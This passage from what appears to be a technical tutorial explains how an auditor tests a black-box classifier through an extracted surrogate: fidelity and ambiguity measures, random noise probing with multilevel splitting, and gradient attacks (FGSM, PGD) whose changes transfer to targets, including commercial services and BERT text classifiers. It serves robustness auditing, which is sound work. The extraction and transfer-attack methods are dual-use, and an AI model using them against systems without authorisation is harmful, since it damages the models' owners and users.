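Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the surrogate. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with it.

Three of the tasks used US census records to predict a person's income bracket, whether they had moved house and whether they had a job. With an extraction method called Knockoff Nets, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three, but ambiguity ranged from 20% to 100% across them. Discrepancy was much lower. At dropout rates up to 3%, it was 8% to 10% for income, about 4% to 5% for employment and close to zero for moving house.

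On the last task, ambiguity at those same low rates was between 40% and 100%, even though no single variant differed noticeably from the surrogate. This can happen because an input counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants changes its label. If each variant changed the label of a different person among 5,000, ambiguity would be 100% and discrepancy 0.02%. High ambiguity is therefore a reason not to trust the surrogate's label for a particular person. Discrepancy is more informative for an auditor who wants an overall failure rate, and a discrepancy of 10% is enough to matter.

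The pattern was similar elsewhere. For chest X-rays, fidelity was about 96% at every dropout rate, while ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70% and discrepancy stayed below 4.35%. For the income task, the variants also differed in how unequally they treated Black and white people, so a surrogate can match the target overall and still misrepresent whom the target's errors affect.

Baltz and colleagues call their estimate conservative because dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one surrogate and each surrogate shared its target's architecture. That is reasonable as a claim about how many different surrogates exist, but it is less clear that the dropout variants resemble what an auditor would get by running the extraction again. Switching off neurons damages a network, and with the second extraction method, fidelity on the income task fell visibly as the dropout rate rose. Some of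 the disagreement therefore probably comes from variants that are worse copies of the target. The study found high ambiguity using only ordinary inputs, and it leaves robustness and the transfer of attacks as open questions.

Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, give another reason not to rely on dropout. They trained several kinds of surrogate on the same answers from image classifiers, hoping that a varied group would match the target better than a single surrogate. The versions produced by dropout made almost the same predictions. Separately trained networks differed more, and networks of six different architectures differed most. Combining those six raised fidelity to the smallest target only from 85.18% to 86.96%. The two studies are compatible because Pape and colleagues measured the average spread over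 50 versions, whereas ambiguity depends on the rarest exceptions among thousands. They also used dropout only near the network's output.

### What researchers recommend reporting

Oliynyk and colleagues found that no single score appears in all 47 of the image-classifier studies they reviewed. They recommend that every study report accuracy and fidelity, along with the target's own accuracy, because the surrogate's accuracy means little without it. If the dataset comes with a test set, researchers should leave it unmodified so that others can compare results. They should also state what data the attacker had, what the target returned, which models were pretrained and the size of the query budget. Answers used only to check the surrogate, such as those for the auditor's 1,000 comparison photographs, count towards that budget.

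Studies also report the transfer rate as a sign that two models are similar near their decision boundaries. But the 12 studies that Oliynyk and colleagues compared used perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.9, so their transfer rates can't be ranked against each other.

The choice of target also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers often test extraction on weak classifiers they trained themselves, and recommend using public, well-trained ones instead. On ImageNet classifiers that averaged 73.1% accuracy, their copies averaged 36.3%, and the copies tended to be worse when the target was better. These copies all used one small architecture, and a larger one did worse on the three datasets where they tried it. An auditor of a strong commercial model should not expect the fidelity that papers report for small models.

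These recommendations are meant for comparing extraction methods. A study can follow all of them and still measure agreement only on ordinary inputs, so a tester needs further checks before using a surrogate.

### Checks before using a surrogate

**Noisy inputs.** The auditor adds noise to 200 fresh photographs, at the strength she means to test, and sends them to both models. If the models agree on 180, fidelity at that noise level is 90%, with a 95% confidence range of about 85% to 93%. By the inequality above, their failure rates on such photographs probably differ by no more than 15 points. She should also look separately at the photographs on which the noise changed at least one model's label, because weak noise leaves most labels unchanged, and overall agreement can then be high even if the models never fail on the same photographs.

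**Inputs near the boundary.** Jagielski and colleagues noticed that surrogates match the target most easily on inputs that are typical of their class, so average fidelity hides how well the two agree near the boundary, where crafted probes end up. To check this region with few queries, an auditor can blend a photograph that both models label "stop" into one that both label "yield". She can find where the surrogate's label switches without querying the target. If it switches 43% of the way along, she sends the target the blends at 38% and 48%. If the target also switches from "stop" to "yield" between them, it has a boundary within about five percentage points of the surrogate's along that line. Testing a hundred pairs takes 200 queries. Poor results are a strong warning, but good results are weaker evidence because crafted changes move in other directions than the line between two photographs.

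**Several surrogates trained on the same answers.** This check uses no new queries. The auditor trains, say, five surrogates on her 3,500 pairs, with new random starts and preferably more than one architecture, and keeps those with similar fidelity. She then runs one fixed set of altered photographs through all of them. Wherever two surrogates give different labels, the target can match at most one of them. If d₁ and d₂ are their rates of disagreement with the target, and d₁₂ is their rate of disagreement with each other, then

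d₁ + d₂ ≥ d₁₂

So if two surrogates disagree on 30% of the altered photographs, at least one of them disagrees with the target on 15% or more, and she knows this before sending the target any of the photographs. But even perfect agreement among all five surrogates would not show that the target agrees too, because they learned from the same answers, with the same gaps, and may share weaknesses that the target does not have.

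## Probing the surrogate with random inputs

The noisy photographs in the first of those checks were random probes. Testers also use random probes to measure *average-case robustness*, how often a model stays correct on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The auditor can run millions of them through her surrogate without querying the target. But random probes need no gradients, so for most purposes she should send them straight to the target instead.

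### Uniform inputs, noise and natural corruptions

"Random testing" can refer to three different tests, and they estimate different failure rates.

With *uniformly random inputs*, the tester draws every value independently from its allowed range. The failure rate is the share of all possible inputs on which the model fails. This rate is meaningless for photographs, because random pixels almost always look like static, which has no correct label. The rate is meaningful when every combination of values is a possible situation and someone has written down what the model must not do. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft. Its inputs are positions, directions and speeds, and it fails when its steering decision violates one of ten safety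 properties.

To test with *noise added to real inputs*, the tester takes a photograph with a known label, changes its pixel values by random amounts and checks the model's answer. The failure rate is the chance that noise of this kind makes the model fail, averaged over photographs. Researchers call the chance that the answer stays correct *probabilistic robustness*. The average can hide a lot of variation between photographs. In *PRBench*, a comparison of 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value to small photographs. An ordinarily trained classifier stayed correct 97.64% of the time overall, but it stayed correct under at least 99% of the noise samples for only 89.82% of the photographs. Most of the failures therefore came from about a tenth of the photographs.

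The tester can apply *natural corruptions*, which are changes that cameras, weather or file formats might cause, such as blur, fog or low contrast. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known set, ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The failure rate is the share of photographs that a model mislabels at a given corruption and severity. The average over all 75 combinations is not the failure rate on the road, because fog is less common there than in the benchmark.

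Small choices in the set-up can change the result a lot. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the noise setting to 0.12, the same classifier stayed correct 47% of the time under uniform noise but only about 30% of the time under two bell-shaped kinds. A tester often has no good way to choose between such distributions, so *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a measure that assumes no particular one. File format also matters. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a classifier was 57% accurate on severely noisy images held in memory, but 10% accurate on the published versions, which JPEG compression had altered slightly.

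### The estimate and its margin of error

Suppose the owner allows the auditor 3,000 further queries to test the target under mild noise. She already has the target's answers to 4,500 unaltered photographs, about 4,050 of them correct. She picks 3,000 of the correctly labeled photographs at random, adds fresh noise to each and sends them to the target. She leaves out the photographs that the target already mislabels because those errors would obscure the effect of the noise.

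With N probes, her estimate of the failure rate p is the share that fail:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[T(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here T is the target, xᵢ a photograph, δᵢ its noise and yᵢ its correct label. If she sees a reasonable number of both failures and successes, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

With 60 failures in 3,000, the estimate is 2% and the interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.5%.

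With no failures, the formula gives a failure rate of 0% with no margin of error, which is clearly wrong. She can instead ask how high the true rate could be before seeing no failures would be very surprising. If the rate is p, the chance that 3,000 independent probes all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For other sample sizes N, the bound is about 3/N.

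The calculation requires independent probes. If she had made 30 noisy versions of each of 100 photographs, her 3,000 results would cover only 100 photographs, and the bound would be too optimistic. The bound also holds only at its stated confidence. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that no finite sample can verify with certainty that the share of noise around an image that causes failure stays below a set limit.

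### Rarer failures and multilevel splitting

To measure a low failure rate p with a standard error of p/10, plain sampling needs about 100/p probes, which is 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Webb and colleagues use *multilevel splitting*, an older statistical method that breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

The method needs to know how close each probe comes to failing, so it uses the margin

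s(x) = maxᵢ≠c (zᵢ(x) − z_c(x))

where zᵢ is the model's score for label i and c is its label for the unaltered image. The margin is negative while the label holds and reaches zero when another label ties with it. For a single image and uniform noise within the perturbation limit, the steps are:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy versions of the image and compute the margin of each.
2. Find the level that the top tenth reach. By construction, a random version reaches this level with a probability of about 0.1.
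3. Discard the other nine tenths and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, say 1,000. Reject any step that takes it outside the limit or back below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Find the level that the top tenth of the moved copies reach, and repeat steps 3 to 5.
6. When at least a tenth of the copies have a margin of zero or more, count the share that do. Multiply this share by the 0.1 from every earlier level.

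If the tester passes nine levels and then finds that 40% of the copies fail, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 billion. This takes about 90 million runs of the model, since each level needs 10,000 × 1,000 steps, while plain sampling would need about 250 billion. If there are no failures, the levels keep rising but never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold and treat the rate as zero.

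They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Because the network had only six inputs, other researchers had been able to prove which of 500 properties it could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated and none of the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations, even with 10 billion samples per property. On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Larger images needed more steps per level.

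Another standard approach, importance sampling, draws more of its noise from regions where failures are likely and corrects for this afterwards. This requires knowing where those regions are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) tried it on a digit classifier with just two layers of 20 neurons and found a huge number of separate regions around one image that the sampling would have to cover.

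The auditor can easily run splitting on her surrogate, but not on the target. The target's interface returns only labels, without the margins that splitting needs, and nobody would allow her 90 million queries.

### From noise failures to the nearest failure

A model that rarely fails under noise may still fail after a tiny crafted change. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, whose decision boundary is flat. Let d be the distance from a photograph to that boundary (a distance here, not a disagreement rate), and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single number, also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier fails when this number exceeds d, so

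failure rate = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

Suppose σ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies of an image. Since Φ(−2.33) ≈ 0.01, the boundary is about 0.23 from the image. With n pixel values, the noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). A crafted change can therefore be about 167 times shorter than the noise and still succeed. If that change were spread evenly, it would alter each pixel value by less than a sixth of one step on the usual scale of 256.

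*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that the gap between random and worst-case changes grows with √n for linear classifiers. Fawzi (2016) extended the analysis in *Robustness of classifiers* to classifiers whose boundaries curve only moderately.

The formula also shows that a random test with no failures can rule out only nearby boundaries. If 3,000 noisy copies of one photograph all keep their label, the failure rate for that photograph is probably below 0.1%, which puts a flat boundary at least 0.31 away. Showing that the boundary is at least 0.5 away would take about 10 million copies. Showing that it is at least 1 away is impractical, because the failure rate at that distance is below 10⁻²³.

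### How closely real networks follow the linear case

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the linear formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the nearest failure by repeated gradient steps. They tested classifiers of small and large photographs, some trained normally, some on noisy images and one on crafted probes (*adversarial training*). In most cases, the nearest failure they found was about as far away as the formula predicts. The adversarially trained classifier deviated most, with failures further away than predicted.

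The formula works less well for single images. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted an error with one particular wrong label at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found an error at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An adversarially trained digit classifier did not fit the pattern at all, because its training had made it more robust to small crafted changes without improving its accuracy on noisy images.

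Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If a fraction μ < 1/2 of noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. With 1% failures at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. But the theorem does not guarantee a failure that close to the clean photograph.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) searched for crafted changes that would make a standard classifier of large photographs fail, and found one for 94.2% of images. They then gave each of those images 2,000 random changes, up to ten times as long as its crafted one. The classifier misclassified only 2.5% of the images even once. With small two-label classifiers of 32 by 32 images, the share was typically 2.57% for random changes up to five times as long as the crafted one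 and 40.57% for those up to ten times as long.

These results fit with Ford's. On large photographs, noise has to be about 167 times as long as the nearest crafted change before 1% of copies fail, so noise ten times as long should almost never work. Sutton and colleagues prove that for a flat boundary at distance ε, a change drawn uniformly at random from those of length up to δ succeeds with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For large photographs and δ = 10ε, this is far too small to expect any success in 2,000 tries. The noise worked more often than that, so either the boundaries curve towards some of the images, or the attack found longer changes than necessary.

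Researchers have disagreed more about whether training against noise also protects against crafted changes. Ford and colleagues found that it helped moderately. Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit, and the results in *PRBench* are starker still:

| Training of the classifier | Stays correct under uniform noise (up to 0.03) | Correct under a strong set of crafted attacks |
|---|---|---|
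| Ordinary | 97.64% | 0% |
| On noisy images | 99.12% | 0% |
| On crafted probes | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The noise column covers only images that the classifier initially labelled correctly, while the attack column covers all test images. Even so, a tester who saw only the noise column could not tell that the last classifier withstands many attacks and the other two withstand none.

Good accuracy under noise also does not guarantee good accuracy under natural corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on blurred and noisy images but reduced it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe loss of contrast.

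Whether average-case robustness is the right measure depends on where the input changes come from. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, and that proving a large network free of failures is usually impractical. They accept that their measure may be unsuitable when a capable adversary chooses the inputs, since the adversary needs only one failure, however rare.

### When a surrogate helps with random probes

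Suppose the target's true failure rate under the auditor's mild noise is 0.5%. With her 3,000 extra queries, she would expect to see about 15 failures. That would give her a usable estimate of the target's own failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.8%.

Suppose she instead runs a million noisy photographs through her surrogate and 0.5% of them fail. The sampling error is about ±0.014 percentage points, but this is the surrogate's failure rate, and running more probes would only make that estimate more precise. If all she knows is that the two models disagree on at most 2% of such photographs, the disagreement bound puts the target's failure rate anywhere from 0% to 2.5%. If they disagree on exactly 2%, the target must fail on at least 1.5%, which is at least three times her figure. This is because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, and the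 surrogate is wrong on only 0.5% of the photographs.

She would also need to query the target to establish the 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than 2% of noisy photographs, she has to send the target about 150 of them and see no disagreement. If the surrogate labels all 150 correctly, so does the target. Those 150 answers alone put the target's failure rate below about 2%, and the million surrogate probes do not lower that bound.

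As with crafted probes, fidelity on ordinary photographs cannot replace this check. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a classifier that is 92.0% accurate on ordinary test images and 87.3% accurate on slightly noisy ones. The paper also builds a copy of it that returns a random label whenever an image looks statistically unusual. The copy does this for 175 of 10,000 ordinary images, so the two classifiers agree on at least 98.25% of them. It does so for 9,874 of 10,000 noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on the noisy set to about 11%.

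Engineers met the same problem when they replaced slow simulations of physical systems with fast approximations. Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, showed that sampling a surrogate can give a wrong failure probability however accurate the surrogate is. If a bridge's strength always exceeds its load by a tiny margin, a surrogate that underestimates the strength by twice that margin is extremely accurate, yet it predicts that the bridge always fails. Small errors matter whenever many samples fall close to the boundary between success and failure. Under mild noise, the photographs that fail are mostly those that were already near a boundary, which is also where surrogates match the target least well. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, describe a remedy that runs the real system on the samples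 nearest the boundary. This is one of several ways to correct a surrogate's bias with a few checks on the target.

A surrogate is more useful for choosing which random probes to send to the target than for estimating the target's failure rate. Splitting, for example, finds noisy photographs that the surrogate gets wrong. Its estimate of the surrogate's tiny failure rate is worthless for the target, because the two models would realistically disagree on a far larger share of inputs. But the auditor can send the photographs to the target, and each one it gets wrong is a confirmed failure that plain sampling would almost certainly have missed.

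She can also use the surrogate to choose which conditions to test. If she spreads 3,000 queries evenly over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, each gets 40, and 40 successes in a row still leave an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate. If she first runs all 75 on the surrogate and then spends 300 queries on each of the ten that look worst, 300 successes in a row on one of them lower its bound to about 1%. But the surrogate may rank the conditions wrongly. If the target had undergone adversarial training and the surrogate had not, the surrogate might do well on low-contrast images while the target failed badly, as in Ford and colleagues' experiment. She should therefore keep some queries for conditions on which the surrogate did well.

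## Crafting inputs on the surrogate and carrying them over to the target

Crafting probes, unlike generating random ones, requires the surrogate's gradients. Crafted probes often make the target fail too, even though the auditor computed them without seeing the target's internals. A short calculation shows why, and how much weaker such a probe can be than one computed on the target itself.

### One step along the gradient

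The simple attack described earlier, which shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, is called the *fast gradient sign method*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

Take an invented image of a stop sign with only four pixels, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), and a surrogate that answers "stop" when this score is positive and "yield" when it is negative:

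2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.2

The image scores 0.5, so the surrogate answers "stop". To raise the loss, the auditor has to lower the score. The auditor darkens the first and third pixels by ε = 0.1 and brightens the other two by the same amount, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.3, and the surrogate answers "yield".

The target uses a different score, which she cannot see:

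3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄ − 2.5

The target's score for the original image is 0.4. Her change to the second pixel raises the score slightly, but the other three changes lower it by more, for a net fall of 0.5 to −0.1, and the target also outputs "yield". A change computed on the target would have lowered the score by 0.7. Hers is one of only three, out of the 16 ways to shift every pixel up or down by 0.1, that change the target's output.

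Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for two-label logistic regression, no change within the same per-pixel limit does more damage than this one. They attacked a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. If a model has n weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, so the method works better when there are more pixels.

The auditor should use the whole perturbation limit, even if a smaller change already breaks the surrogate. In the example, the surrogate switches to "yield" once each pixel has moved by just over 0.0625. If she had stopped there, the target's score would have fallen only to about 0.09, and the target would still have answered "stop". For the same reason, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) looks for the change within the limit that the surrogate gets wrong with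 the most confidence, rather than the smallest change that fools it.

### Many small steps

A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further on. *Projected gradient descent* recomputes the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value back to the limit. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

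Suppose the auditor changes two pixels by u and v, each by at most 0.1, and the surrogate's loss changes by 10u + v − 200uv. At the start the gradient is (10, 1), so the one-step method raises both pixels by 0.1. This lowers the loss by 0.9, making the image easier for the surrogate to classify. Projected gradient descent with α = 0.025 also raises both pixels at first, to (0.025, 0.025). But the gradient there is (5, −4), so from the second step on the method raises u and lowers v. After six steps it reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 2.9 higher than at the start.

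Where the search ends can depend on where it starts, so testers often run it from several random points within the limit and keep the worst result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that other attacks based only on gradients will not do much better, but accept that a few isolated, much worse points may exist. An auditor who runs this attack on her surrogate can therefore be fairly confident of finding changes close to the worst for it. How bad those changes are for the target depends on how similar the two models' gradients are.

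### Why the change also harms the target

Let h be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at a photograph, and g the gradient of the target's loss at the same photograph. The calculation is easiest if ε limits the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The auditor's best single step on the surrogate then has length ε and points along h:

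δ = ε · h/‖h‖

For a small step, the target's loss changes by the dot product of δ and g:

ΔL ≈ δ · g = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

Suppose ε = 0.5, ‖g‖ = 5 and cos θ = 0.2. The step raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A white-box step along the target's own gradient has cos θ = 1 and raises the loss by 2.5. For a random direction in a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, cos θ is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. A random step of the same length therefore changes the loss by about 0.006 and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

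With cos θ = 0.2, the gradients are 78 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular. The surrogate's step is still almost 80 times as effective as a typical random one, because in so many dimensions nearly all random directions are even closer to perpendicular to the target's gradient. But it is only a fifth as effective as a white-box step. If the target's loss has to rise by 1 before its answer changes, a white-box step needs a length of 0.2 and the surrogate's step needs a length of 1. At ε = 0.5, the surrogate's step would therefore leave the target's answer unchanged, although a white-box step of length 0.2 would change it.

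Under a per-pixel limit, how well an attack transfers depends on whether the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign at each pixel. If all pixels matter equally to the target and the signs agree on 60% of them, the sign method raises the target's loss by 60% − 40% = 20% of what a white-box step would achieve. Papernot and colleagues used a standard statistical test of independence to check whether the signs are related in practice. Two random sign patterns scored 596, while their surrogates, each paired with a digit-recognition target, scored between 61,403 and 88,813. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. These scores rule out coincidence, but a higher score did not always mean better transfer, since the surrogate with the lowest score produced the attacks that transferred best.

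The formula assumes that the target's loss is nearly linear over the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this assumption, finding that networks bend more along the sign-method direction than along random ones. Mądry and colleagues found that as the limit grows, harmful changes are less and less related to the gradient at the original image, and some point against it. So the formula describes the first small step well but is only a rough guide to where a long search ends up.

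*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that different large image classifiers trained on ImageNet have orthogonal gradients, which would make cos θ zero. Yet attacks between those models transferred well when any wrong label counted as success. The gradients may have been only nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.02 is easy to mistake for zero, but it is about eight times the typical value for a random direction, and an attack can accumulate the effect over many steps. The curvature of the loss may also contribute.

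### Three factors that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues derive the formula above and identify three quantities that affect how well an attack transfers:

- The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖. This belongs to the target alone. The larger it is, the more damage any well-aimed change does, whichever surrogate it comes from.
- Gradient alignment, cos θ. This belongs to the pair of models and gives the share of the white-box damage that the surrogate's step achieves.
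- The variability of the surrogate's loss. This is the variance of the loss at the altered input when one retrains the surrogate on different samples of data. If it is high, the attack has probably found a weakness that this particular surrogate has by accident.

They tested these factors on classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others with their true labels, so the surrogates were independent. They compared several kinds of model, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each in a more and a less complex version. They controlled complexity mainly through regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions.

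For each kind of model, the less complex target had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. This comparison holds only between models of the same kind, because the model with the largest gradients, a logistic regression, was not the easiest to fool. Attacks tended to do more damage to the target, relative to a white-box attack, when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates with more variable losses. The main findings held in a second test on Android malware detectors, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

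Some attacks also transferred to random forests, which have no gradients. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which compares individual pixels with thresholds. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that shifts almost every pixel is likely to cross a threshold in each tree. The forests were much more robust in malware detection, where the attack changed only a few features.

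Demontis and colleagues recommend a simple, strongly regularised surrogate for attackers who know nothing about the target. Juuti and colleagues found that inputs transfer best when the surrogate's architecture matches the target's. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the recommendation is based on averages over many targets and concerns regularisation more than the number of layers. An auditor has only one target, so she should try a simple, strongly regularised surrogate and, if she can guess the architecture, a matched one too.

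She can measure the third factor by retraining her surrogate on different samples of her 3,500 pairs. Measuring the first two separately requires the target's gradient. She cannot measure even their product, ‖g‖ cos θ, from labels alone. If the owner returned precise probabilities, she could measure it by sending a photograph and a copy moved slightly along h, then dividing the change in loss by the length of the step.

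### The first tests on extracted surrogates

Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers on three online services. They had uploaded at least 50,000 handwritten digits to each service, which trained a model on them automatically, so they knew the training data but not the weights. They then built a surrogate using only the labels the target returned, altered all 10,000 standard test digits with the one-step method at ε = 0.3, and sent the altered digits to the target. In this experiment, the MetaMind surrogate started from 150 test digits instead of digits drawn on a trackpad.

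| Service | Target's accuracy before the attack | Surrogate | Queries for training | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | Neural network | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

The last column includes digits that the targets misread even before the attack, so it is not exactly a transfer rate. Amazon's model misread 7.83% of the test digits before the attack. If all of those stayed wrong, the attack made the model misread (96.19 − 7.83)/92.17, or about 95.9%, of the digits it had first read correctly. The same calculation gives about 83% for MetaMind and 88% for Google. The true transfer rates could be higher if the alteration made the targets correctly read some digits they had initially misread.

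Amazon's documentation stated that its service used logistic regression, so the surrogate had the same form as the target. The one-step method works especially well on such models. The researchers could not find out what type of model Google used, but more careful querying raised the misclassification rate against it to 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

These tests lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the surrogate's gradients. Juuti and colleagues made this comparison when they repeated the extraction method on their own digit classifiers, with changes limited to 64/255. Random changes fooled the target 7.5% of the time, one-step changes 24.4% and iterated changes 57.4%. The random changes were slightly larger overall than the crafted ones, so their lower success rate was due to their direction. A tester who used only the one-step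 method would have reported less than half the failure rate found by the iterated method with the same surrogate.

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, ran a similar test on text. They fine-tuned four BERT classifiers, two for the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews and two for the topics of news articles and blog posts, and treated them as online services that return probabilities. To extract each classifier, they sent it as many reviews or news articles from other sources as it had training examples, then fine-tuned another copy of BERT on the answers. The smallest extraction took 7,098 queries, which would have cost about $7 at Google's prices for its own language service.

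A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount the way a pixel can, so the sign method does not apply directly to text. But BERT converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and the surrogate's gradient with respect to those numbers shows which words affect its answer most. He et al. put typing errors into those words, such as a missing letter, two swapped letters or a misspelling that sounds right. They compared this with three established methods that craft changes on the same surrogate without using its gradients.

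| Target | Transfer with gradients | Best of the three methods without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| News topics | 47.5% | 25.6% |
| Blog topics | 64.9% | 52.9% |

The methods also differ in how they edit the text, so gradients may not explain the whole gap. None of the three methods places its errors at random, so the comparison doesn't measure how often ordinary typing errors would fool the targets.

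Using five times as many queries improved transfer on three of the targets, most of all on blog topics, where it rose to 76.5%. The extra queries made little difference on Trustpilot reviews, where the first surrogate was already about as accurate as the target. When the targets returned only labels, transfer fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, while the surrogates' accuracy fell by less than 3. Architecture also affected transfer more than accuracy. On news topics, the target and surrogate were each either a smaller or a larger BERT. Across the four pairings, surrogate accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 91.0%, while transfer ranged from 37.2% to 59.3%. Transfer was higher for both matched pairs than for either mismatched pair.

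These experiments established that the method works, but their rates are a poor guide to current systems. The handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of 0.3, while tests on photographs typically allow about a tenth of that. The targets were also unusually easy to imitate, since one was a linear model and the text classifiers started from the same public weights as their surrogates. On ImageNet, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that few attacks made with existing methods transferred when the attacker needed one particular wrong label. A current commercial system may also answer in free text, which makes it harder to define a wrong answer.

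### Why a transfer rate is only a lower bound

Take a set of inputs that the target labels correctly. For each input x with correct label y, let δ_S be the change that the tester crafts on the surrogate, within the limit ε. With T(x) for the target's label, define

- transfer(x) = 1[T(x + δ_S) ≠ y]
- worst(x) = max over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[T(x + δ) ≠ y]

The first equals 1 if the crafted change makes the target fail. The second equals 1 if any allowed change does. Since δ_S is itself an allowed change, transfer(x) can never exceed worst(x). Averaging over the set gives

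transfer rate ≤ worst-case failure rate

The proof holds for any surrogate. A bad surrogate gives a low transfer rate, which is still a true lower bound on the worst-case failure rate but a less useful one. In the four-pixel example, suppose the target's original score had been 0.6 instead of 0.4. The auditor's change would have lowered it to 0.1 and the target would still have answered "stop", but a change computed on the target would have lowered it to −0.1. She would have recorded a success for the target on an image where it can fail. If the two models share no weaknesses, the transfer rate can be close to zero while the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

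A white-box attack on the target also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, because it may miss the worst change. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks on a smoother surrogate sometimes do more damage than white-box attacks on the target, because the target's irregular loss can trap the search. A tester can raise the bound by trying several attacks and counting an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. If one attack succeeds on 40% of photographs, another succeeds on 35%, and both succeed on the same 20%, the worst-case failure rate is at least 55%.

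The auditor has confirmed 250 failures among the 900 photographs that the target first got right, so the target's worst-case failure rate on those photographs is at least 250/900, or about 28%. Her figure of 54% estimates the rate she would have found by sending all 900 probes, so as a lower bound it is subject to sampling error.

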